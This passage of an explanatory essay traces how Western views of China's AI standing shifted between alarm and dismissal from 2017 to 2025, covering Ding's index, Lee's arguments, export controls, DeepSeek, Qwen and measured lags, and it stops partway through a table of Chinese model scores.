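# How Western assessments of China's AI standing swung between hype and dismissal, 2017–2025

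## China's 2017 plan and the alarm that followed, 2017–2021

Western opinion of China's strength in artificial intelligence has shifted several times since 2017. Western observers became alarmed after the Chinese government published a national AI strategy in July of that year. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many commentators judged China to be years behind, but opinion shifted again in 2025 because of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. "Western" here mostly refers to American officials, executives, analysts and journalists whose views were influential in Washington.

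Some of the disagreement is about measurement. An analyst can judge a country's standing by its inputs (the chips, data, researchers and money available to its developers), its research output, the capability of its best model, or diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy. Around 2017 these measures gave different rankings. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, collected many of the figures in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He reported that China had passed the United States in 2014 in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, but that American and British research had more influence as measured by citations. China accounted for 4 percent of the world's semiconductor production and the United States for 50 percent. The McKinsey Global Institute found China behind both the United States and Britain in diffusion, which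 many Western writers took to be China's strength.

### The plan and its trillion yuan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Few Americans noticed, but by the investor Kai-Fu Lee's account more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 the program beat the world's best player, Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China. Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into its space programme. Two professors who had advised on the national plan used the same comparison.

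The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, but the plan was only partly a reaction to AlphaGo. The government had already put AI on a list of 69 major tasks in 2016 and added it to its science "megaprojects" in February 2017. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had started even earlier.

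The plan, available in English from 1 August 2017 in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), has three stages. By 2020 China's AI was to be in step with the most advanced countries. By 2025 some of its technologies were to lead the world, and by 2030 China was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center". The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. Related industries, such as smart vehicles, were to reach 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same dates.

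These are targets for industrial output. Ding, who worked from the Chinese text, translated the term as "gross output", meaning everything an industry sells to final users and other industries. The trillion yuan was therefore a target for total sales, much of it by private companies, not a state budget. It was still ambitious, since one market research firm put the industry's 2017 output at around 15 billion yuan, and even the 2020 goal meant a tenfold increase in three years.

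Some Western coverage got this right from the start. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that China hoped to build an industry worth nearly $150 billion. Other accounts misreported the figure as planned investment. West and Allen (2018), in *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote of China's "national goal of investing $150 billion in AI", though they described the figure correctly elsewhere in the report. Brookings' *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, an account of a panel discussion in March 2019, repeated that China had "committed to investing" the sum. Two items from one institution cannot show how common the mistake was, but a good English translation had been available for months before either appeared, so the lack of one does not explain it.

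A second inflated number came from VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, who estimated in July 2018 that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not claim that this was government spending or that it was for research, and the method behind the estimate is not public. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's planned $4 billion for AI research as if both measured the same kind of spending.

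In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to estimate how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research. They started with the finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated AI's share of the research budget, using grants from China's national science foundation for basic research and government calls for project proposals for applied research. The share was a few percent for basic research and between 3 and 10 percent for applied research. No accounts exist for military research, so they took the part of the science budget that the ministry left unexplained, assumed that about 60 percent of it paid for research, and applied similar shares.

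They estimated a few billion dollars, and at most closer to $10 billion, which is the same order of magnitude as the US government's planned spending for 2020. They had only low to moderate confidence in the estimate, which relied on a series of assumptions, but were more confident that "tens of billions" was wrong. Even without modelling, the ministry's accounts show that some claims were too high. Reported public spending on research and development in every field, from medicine to agriculture, was about $63 billion in 2018, less than some commentators had assigned to AI alone.

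Acharya and Arnold also looked at guidance funds, the state-backed venture capital funds that Western observers often cited as proof of vast Chinese spending. The funds had raised no more than a third of the capital they had announced. On generous assumptions, the funds invested between $2 billion and $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018, and little of that would have paid for research.

### Lee's case for China

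Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) made the best-known argument that China would overtake the United States in AI, and that argument did not depend on state budgets. Lee had run Google's operations in China and by 2018 headed Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing investment firm with large stakes in AI, so the book's thesis was also his fund's investment thesis. Much of the later alarm repeated the book's conclusion without its conditions.

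Lee argued that the last really significant breakthrough, deep learning, was about nine years old, and that researchers published their methods for anyone to use. AI was now "past the era of research", he said in a radio interview, WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), and had entered a period of implementation, in which companies apply known methods to banking, driving or image recognition. Implementation calls for many competent engineers and few geniuses, as Fortune (2018) put it in a review of the book, so America's lead in research had lost much of its value. Data remained scarce, because an algorithm generally performs better with more training examples.

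China had more data than anyone. It had more mobile users, who paid for nearly everything by phone and left a record each time. In an interview for McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*, Lee added that Chinese entrepreneurs moved into new markets very quickly and that the government was "techno-utilitarian", letting companies launch a technology first and correcting the problems afterwards. An American truckers' union could appeal to the president to slow down self-driving lorries, whereas China would let companies put the lorries on the road and improve them with the data they collected.

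Lee's assessment of individual fields was more cautious than the title of the book suggests. In the same interview, he said the United States led in internet services but China was catching up. He thought the American lead was substantial in business AI, which uses records held by banks, insurers and hospitals, and would probably last five years or longer because most Chinese firms had not yet organized their data. He expected China to lead in perception, such as face recognition, because its citizens would more readily trade privacy for convenience. He considered the two countries evenly matched in robots and autonomous vehicles.

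Reports of his forecast for the overall result differed. *A tale of two tech giants* (Xing, 2018), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Lee predicted in the book that China would have a slight lead in five years, and that he told an audience in Shanghai the United States was at least ten years ahead in fundamental research. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, a notice of a talk in New York, put China ahead in business AI "in as few as two years". That is hard to reconcile with what he told McKinsey, unless "business AI" here means commercial AI in general.

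Lee's argument assumed that no new breakthrough would come, as he acknowledged. Stanford Engineering quoted him as saying, "Without big breakthroughs, it is hard for the U.S to maintain its lead." If another discovery on the scale of deep learning arrived, the country with the best researchers would have the advantage again, and a store of payment records might be worth little.

### The alarm in Washington

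By the end of the decade, Lee's division of labour had become common in American policy writing. In a later essay on who would lead in AI, Brookings credited the United States with a strong lead in discovery but thought China increasingly likely to dominate industrial application.

Companies found the argument useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from an online publication about AI policy, collects examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI that matches people at most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the misuse of users' data, warned that limits on face recognition would let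 Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology firms to work with the military. These speakers may have been right despite their interest in the argument, but none of them offered a measurement of what Chinese systems could do.

The most official expression of the alarm was the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. He had forecast in 2017 that China would be ahead by 2025. Transformer quotes the commissioners' warning that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." They asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on the sale of chip-making equipment.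 The warning led to export controls in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls targeted China's weakness in chips, which Ding had measured four years earlier.

### Ding's index

Ding published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018, eight months after the plan and six before Lee's book. The paper set out to correct several "myths", including the claim that China was winning an AI arms race. To test this claim, Ding built an AI Potential Index from four drivers of progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector. For each driver, Ding took one or more measures available for both China and the United States, converted them to shares of the world total, and averaged them. A country's index score is the simple average of its four results, so a score of 100 would mean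 it controlled all of the technology.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015); financing for makers of one type of AI chip (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); funding for start-ups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
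| **Index** | **Average of the four** | **17** | **33** |

China trailed the United States in every driver except data, and overall stood at about half the American level. This comparison weighted the drivers equally, whereas Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that data was the "primary means of production" in AI and would outweigh China's other deficits. To test this argument, Ding calculated that data would need over four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to draw level.

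The table allows a more exact answer. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, China's total is 20*w* + 48.5 and the American total is 5.5*w* + 124.6, so the two are equal when *w* is about 5.2. Ding multiplied the data score by a factor *x*, divided the other scores by the same *x*, and found parity at *x* = 2.29. Ding treated 2.29 as "more than two" and so put the relative weight at more than four, but squaring 2.29 also gives about 5.2. The argument for Chinese parity through data alone therefore needed a somewhat more extreme assumption than Ding claimed.

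Ding called the index a "first-cut estimate" and acknowledged its faults. It used the number of mobile users as a proxy for data because no figure existed for the American share of the world's data. Nobody could quantify the quality of that data or exceptional research talent. The conference figures stopped at 2015. Experts surveyed by other researchers disagreed on how much each driver mattered, so the index weighted the drivers equally for convenience.

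Investment was the least reliable part of the index. One source put investment in Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion and in American ones at $17.2 billion, while another put them at $9.6 billion and $14.8 billion. China's share of world funding for AI start-ups had jumped from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Ding used the 2017 figure, and the 2016 figure would have lowered China's score from 17 to about 14. China's overall score trailed the American one either way, but the index was a rough measure if the choice of year could change a score that much.

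The detail behind the scores has held up better than the scores themselves. Developers train AI systems mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in GPUs, but none of the ten largest Chinese ones did. China's factories met less than 13 percent of its demand for integrated circuits, and Ding doubted that China would catch up soon, "if it happens at all". Chinese research teams could quickly reproduce the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world but made few fundamental advances of their own.

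Lee conceded that the United States led in research but claimed that China led in putting AI to use, so Ding's index did not answer him directly. Ding later addressed that claim in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, arguing that China was also weak at diffusion. He cited regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

Chinese strategists described China's position in similar terms. In the 2017 plan, the State Council conceded that China still lagged behind the developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. In a November 2017 book, which Ding translated in part, researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government institute called the United States "undoubtedly the forerunner" in AI research. They titled the section on China "from 'running after' to 'setting the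 pace'".

Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported the same outlook in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). He found that Chinese leaders thought AI critical to future military and economic power, but saw major weaknesses relative to the United States in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. These admissions may be slightly exaggerated, since officials in any country who want money for a programme have a reason to describe a gap, but the weaknesses are the same ones Ding found in the market data.

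### How the alarm held up

The people who raised the alarm were right that China was gaining in AI. Its share of presentations at the AAAI conference rose from 12 percent in 2010 to over 20 percent in 2015, and more than half of the AI companies ever founded in China dated from 2014 to 2016. China could quickly copy any published algorithm, so it was going to be a serious competitor, and the State Council treated AI as a national priority.

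They mistook ambition and data for capability. A target for 2030 shows what a government wants, and some of those who cited it misstated what it measured. The argument from data was stronger, but its premise was failing as Lee wrote. In June 2017, a month before the plan, Google researchers had published the transformer, a new neural network design that made large language models possible. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how far the approach could go. These AI systems learn to process and produce language chiefly from very large amounts of text, much of it on the open web, and they need many advanced chips, so the data from China's billion mobile wallets gave it little help in building them.

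Ding's index also left out the quality of the best model a country could build, because in 2018 hardly anyone compared countries that way. Even in 2021, when the commission reported and a Beijing institute released a very large model called WuDao 2.0, Western debate about China was still mostly about plans, patents and data. By 2023, when Lee's five years ended, Western commentators were comparing chatbots.

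## Why many commentators judged China years behind, 2022–2024

After ChatGPT's release, many commentators concluded that China was years behind. They could now compare Chinese products with ChatGPT, and the export controls imposed the month before gave them reason to expect that Chinese companies would run short of computing power. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a later commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the conventional wisdom before 2025 was that the United States had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford so much computing. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post that collects failed predictions, quotes a blunter verdict from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who saw "no appreciable risk" from any non-Western country.

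### Export controls, ChatGPT and Ernie Bot

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out rules requiring suppliers to get a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced chips. The bureau would normally refuse a licence if the factory was Chinese-owned. Officials justified the rules on military grounds, but one also cited China's aim, set in its 2017 plan, of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

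Baidu presented Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used slides and prerecorded examples instead of a live demonstration. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10 percent and closed 6.4 percent down, a loss of about $3 billion, Taylor (2023) reported in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*. Li claimed the bot was close to ChatGPT and even to GPT-4, but admitted it was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it. At first only people with invitation codes could try it, NDTV reported, whereas OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public. China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, conceded the same month that China would have to wait for comparable results, according to The Nation's *China’s Race to Become an AI Superpower*.

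The recordings suggested that Baidu lacked confidence in its model, but they were poor evidence of how far behind the model was. Fortune (2023) reported that seven months later Li had a new version answer questions live and declared it "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". By then the original launch had become a standard example of Chinese weakness.

### "Years, not months"

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding gave the fullest statement of this view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They wrote that in large language models China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors. Toner worked at CSET, Xiao was at Columbia University, and Ding, who had built the 2018 index, by then taught at George Washington University.

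Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote the article to answer people who were still alarmed. In May 2023 Sam Altman had told the Senate that one danger of regulating AI was that China might make faster progress, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, had called America's position "relatively precarious". Toner, Xiao and Ding replied that China was in no position to surge ahead, so Congress could regulate without giving up the lead. They compared the fear of China to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. Like Altman and Wang, they were arguing for a policy, and their case for regulation was easier to make if China was far behind.

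Toner, Xiao and Ding's most direct evidence for the size of the gap was what Chinese AI researchers, whom they did not name or number, had told them. These researchers thought Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. A gap of two or three years would put the Chinese models of June 2023 level with the American models of 2020 or 2021, the period of GPT-3.

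They also argued that Chinese progress depended on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, comparing China to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream who would probably slow down if the leaders did. They cited a long 2022 survey of large models by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, as a sign of the strain of keeping up. A Google researcher found soon after its publication that large parts of it were plagiarised.

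The same institute had released WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021. Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI", mainly because it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and adding more improves a model only if data and computing power grow too. The total was also misleading because WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models for language, images and other tasks. The standard version of its main language model had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's. Another version had 198 billion, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only some of its parameters to process any given piece of text. The institute published no paper on the 1.75-trillion-parameter system, so outsiders could not check what it could do.

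China's chip factories were several generations behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese-made chips. One of those three was Huawei's PanGu-α, which its developers had apparently trained with much less computing power than a model of its size needed.

The last main reason these commentators gave was censorship. A language model can produce text on any subject, and developers had no precise way to stop it from discussing forbidden ones. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models could not even count to ten, because that would include eight and nine, which together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Draft rules from April 2023 would also have required developers to verify the truth and accuracy of their training data, which is very hard to do with text collected from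 the web.

### The review of 26 models

The chip count came from a study that two of the three had published in April. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, reviewed 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the models they considered most significant, based on number of parameters and training compute, the total calculation used in training. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, hardware, test results and rules on access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and read Chinese online discussions.

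Ding and Xiao's table of hardware supports the count. Of the 26 models, three used only Chinese chips, 17 used Nvidia chips (one of them together with Huawei's), and six had no chip-maker they could identify. But 22 of the models came out before the export controls, so the count shows which chips Chinese developers preferred when they could still buy the best ones, and gives little evidence of what they could do without them.

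Ding and Xiao judged the performance of the top Chinese models "not far behind" that of the best in the West, a much milder verdict than the one in Foreign Affairs two months later. They based this partly on model size, which they called a rough proxy, and partly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models. For example, the English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding.

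The collected figures also allow a comparison with GPT-3. Compute is measured here in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Model | Released | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters (billions) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | – | 175 | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | April 2021 | 11 | 207 | 796 |
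| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 17 | 245 | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab) | December 2021 | 19 | 260 | 3,634 |

Within a year of GPT-3's release, Huawei built a larger model, but trained it with about a fifth of the computing. The first Chinese models to match GPT-3 in both size and computing came 17 and 19 months after its release. This fits Ding's estimate in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published in June 2023, that Chinese laboratories took about one and a half to two years to produce models that did as well as GPT-3 on various benchmarks.

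A delay of 18 to 24 months could be described as either "not far behind" or "years, not months", so the two assessments differ less than they seem to. All 26 models also came out before ChatGPT, and by the time the article appeared, the standard of comparison had moved to GPT-4.

Ding thought that money and chips alone would not close the gap. He credited ChatGPT's improvement on GPT-3 mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the first model to score well by that prediction. Ding said he had not seen a paper that used the method to train a Chinese language model, though he warned that his review stopped in 2022 and that he might have missed something. But Baidu had listed the method among those it used for Ernie Bot, according to MediaBUZZ's account of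 the launch. Within a year, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) described in detail how the developers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM collected preferences and kept the training stable. On Chinese tasks, the resulting model won on average 15 percent more comparisons than a version trained without the method.

Ding also said that open-source techniques, which let many outsiders find problems and spread improvements, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". That remark became outdated even faster. But his own review included GLM-130B, a Chinese open-weight model, whose developers had published the trained parameters for others to download and run. Before the end of 2023, a Chinese start-up had built its system on an open model from Meta.

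Ding repeated his estimate of "years, not months" to a Senate committee in September 2023. He advised the senators to "keep calm" and said the American lead "should endure" (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). Most of his testimony was about diffusion, the spread of innovations through the economy. He sorted the indicators in a United Nations agency's innovation index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings within each. China's average rank was 13.8 for the capacity to innovate and 47.2 for diffusion, while America's was 11.9 and 26.9. These figures are for technology in general, but they show that Ding's doubts about China did not rest on language models alone.

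### Dissent and the turn in 2024

Some well-placed people never accepted that China was years behind. In April 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named three organisations at the "absolute forefront" of AI: OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He said the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years" (Li, 2023, *Microsoft President*). Smith offered no measurement, and Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, stood to benefit from a sense of urgency. His choice of the Beijing institute also seems odd given Ding and Xiao's findings on WuDao 2.0, but his description of the gap fit the following years better than theirs.

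Some of the gloomier estimates came from inside the Chinese industry. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in a podcast interview that China's technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the top American ones. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported the remark under the headline *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, which omitted Tsai's "possibly" (Le, 2024). Tsai said the export controls had "definitely affected" Alibaba's ability to sell high-end computing to its cloud customers. He expected the problem to last for the short and probably the medium term, but thought China would eventually make its own advanced chips.

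Evidence of a smaller gap appeared within weeks. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on the models behind the chatbot of the same name, reports that a May 2024 version of GLM-4 came close to the leading American systems, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, on standard benchmarks. The last two were only months old. On Chinese-language tests of mathematics and logic, GLM-4 matched the original GPT-4, then 14 months old, but trailed GPT-4 Turbo.

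In July 2024, Tobin and Metz reported in the New York Times article *China closing the AI gap with the rest of the world* that China was catching up. The Chinese company Kuaishou had released its video generator, Kling, to the public while OpenAI's similar Sora was still unavailable. An Alibaba model had reached the top of a ranking of open systems. Kai-Fu Lee's new company, 01.AI, had a model that scored nearly as well as the best American ones, and Lee said it had disproved the belief that China lacked the talent or technology to compete. A dozen technologists and researchers at Chinese companies told the reporters that open-source technology was a key reason China had progressed so quickly.

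A month later, Omaar (2024) went further in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Omaar judged the two countries "neck and neck" in generative AI and thought it was only a matter of time before China caught up. So opinion had begun to shift well before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

### Chips, censorship and imitation

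Of the reasons for judging China years behind, its dependence on American chips was the best supported by later evidence. Even after DeepSeek's success, developers designed most Chinese models to run on Nvidia hardware, according to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, although they had begun to train some on domestic chips. But this dependence did not keep Chinese developers far behind, because the American export controls had gaps. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America’s* blames errors in the 2022 rules, which let Nvidia keep selling slightly altered chips to China. Toner, Xiao and Ding had themselves pointed out that Chinese groups could also legally rent the best American chips through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

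Censorship burdened Chinese AI companies but was a weak basis for forecasting their progress. Ding had expected the government to soften its draft rules, and regulators dropped some of the most daunting requirements after companies objected, as the Taipei Times (2024) noted. The political limits remained, and Kling returned error messages when users mentioned Xi Jinping. But most customers want help with code, mathematics or business tasks, and a refusal to discuss Tiananmen does not affect that work. In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago objects that censored training data can also make a model less reliable on other subjects. If so, the effect has not been large enough to keep Chinese models off the leading benchmarks.

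Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that Chinese laboratories followed foreign research. In 2024, Yiran Chen of Duke University still thought they were better at improving on American work than at inventing something new. That was a reason to doubt that China would take the lead, but a poor reason to expect a long delay, because laboratories that build on others' research can stay close behind as long as the leaders keep advancing.

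Chinese companies had also spent part of the delay in matching GPT-3 waiting. Ding explained in his interview that laboratories at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had to meet commercial targets, so they invested in large models only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. ChatGPT removed that doubt, and by the end of April 2023 Baidu, SenseTime and Alibaba had all announced rivals. Developers could soon start from open-weight models instead of building everything themselves. Ding and Xiao had measured the industry fairly, but before most of this competition began. By May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) put the lag of Chinese models at about three to six months.

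## DeepSeek, Qwen and the reversal of opinion in 2025

Western opinion changed again in 2025, largely because of open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, changed opinion within a week in January, while Alibaba's Qwen models had a slower effect as developers outside China began to use them.

### From Qwen2 to DeepSeek-R1

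Alibaba released Qwen2 on 7 June 2024 and Qwen2.5 on 19 September. In November it previewed QwQ, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only that September, with a preview of o1. Developers noticed the Qwen releases, but few newspapers did.

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and a reasoning model built from it, R1, on 20 January 2025. The company trained R1 on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model tried each problem several times, and the training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of a set of American competition problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2 percent.

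OpenAI kept o1's parameters secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. DeepSeek published a paper on R1's method and released the model's parameters under a licence that allowed almost any use. It charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology stocks at about $1 trillion. Investors had expected AI companies to need ever more chips, and DeepSeek seemed to need few. The day before the sell-off, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", applying to the United States the comparison Kai-Fu Lee had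 used for China's shock at AlphaGo.

### What the cost figure left out

The $5.6 million figure that frightened investors was the cost of one training run for V3, though many reports gave it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek calculated it from 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800, a chip altered to comply with the first American export controls, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $1 billion on servers. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, but that sum also excluded the experiments behind it.

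Many commentators compared the $5.6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres to support their entire business. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, offered a closer comparison when he said that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek had therefore trained a comparable model for several times less, which was impressive but far from a hundredfold saving. Nvidia's shares reached a new record that June.

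### Those who denied a turning point

Amodei gave the Anthropic figure in an essay that argued against the panic. He wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the ongoing fall in training costs. He thought the export controls were still worth having, because a company that uses chips more efficiently can do even more with more of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's work but said it contained no new scientific advance. Both men led competitors of DeepSeek, though Amodei's estimate has held up well.

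Other Americans changed their minds. A 2025 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that most experts its author spoke to believed China trailed "by at most six to nine months—if at all". It also credited DeepSeek with replicating o1 only a month after its unveiling. That is right counting from the full version, released in December 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 came four months after the o1 preview.

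The Trump administration took the opposite view. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

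Lutnick's statement was fair to DeepSeek's models but misleading about Chinese models overall, because by then DeepSeek no longer had the best one. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek's V3.1, the DeepSeek model that CAISI rated highest, scored 138.5. A Qwen model released a month before V3.1 scored 145.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.

### Qwen's slower effect

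CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Western observers had direct evidence of this diffusion because many of the adopters were American companies.

Qwen benefited most. Alibaba published its models in many sizes, including ones small enough to run on a laptop, so developers could pick one and adapt it. Some of the smaller models DeepSeek released with R1 were Qwen models that it had trained further on R1's output. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reported that this was the largest such family.

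Most people outside the industry don't follow download counts, so this evidence reached them late and through executives. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb and a friend of Sam Altman, said in the autumn of 2025 that his company "relies heavily" on Qwen, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China would win in AI, then softened this to say that it was "nanoseconds behind". Huang wanted permission to sell more chips to China, whereas Chesky had little to gain from praising a Chinese supplier.

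Popularity is weak evidence of capability, since developers often choose a model because it is cheap and easy to adapt. A capable model can also be unpopular. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025, but in its first month people downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded R1.

### Eric Schmidt's three estimates

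Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission on AI, took part in each of these swings. At a Washington conference in November 2017, he forecast that China would catch up by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. In May 2024, he said in a television interview that the United States was two or three years ahead, which he called an eternity in his field. On 15 December 2024, he told ABC's *This Week* that he had thought the American lead was a couple of years, but that China had caught up in the previous six months. He mentioned DeepSeek by name in that interview, and the next month he called its success a turning point.

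Schmidt deserves credit for publicly admitting his mistake before R1 was released. But he was wrong each time, in different directions, and his estimates changed by much more than the measured lag did. In May 2024 the lag was about 14 months, roughly half Schmidt's estimate. In December it was still about half a year, so China had not caught up. China was not ahead in 2025 either, because by Epoch AI's measure every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

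### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. To find the lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal.

R1, for example, scored 139.7 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026, so it counts as matching any model that scored up to 140.7. That includes OpenAI's o1-mini, the American leader from 12 September 2024, which scored 136.6, but not the full o1, which entered the data on 17 December and scored 142.7. R1 was released 130 days, or a little over four months, after o1-mini.

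The lag measured this way has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The table applies the same method to seven Chinese models, using the later scores. Its last column shows the percentage by which each model fell short of the best American score on the day of its release.

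| Chinese model | Released | Score | Latest US leader it matched | Lag in months | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4 | 14.8 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 5.5% |
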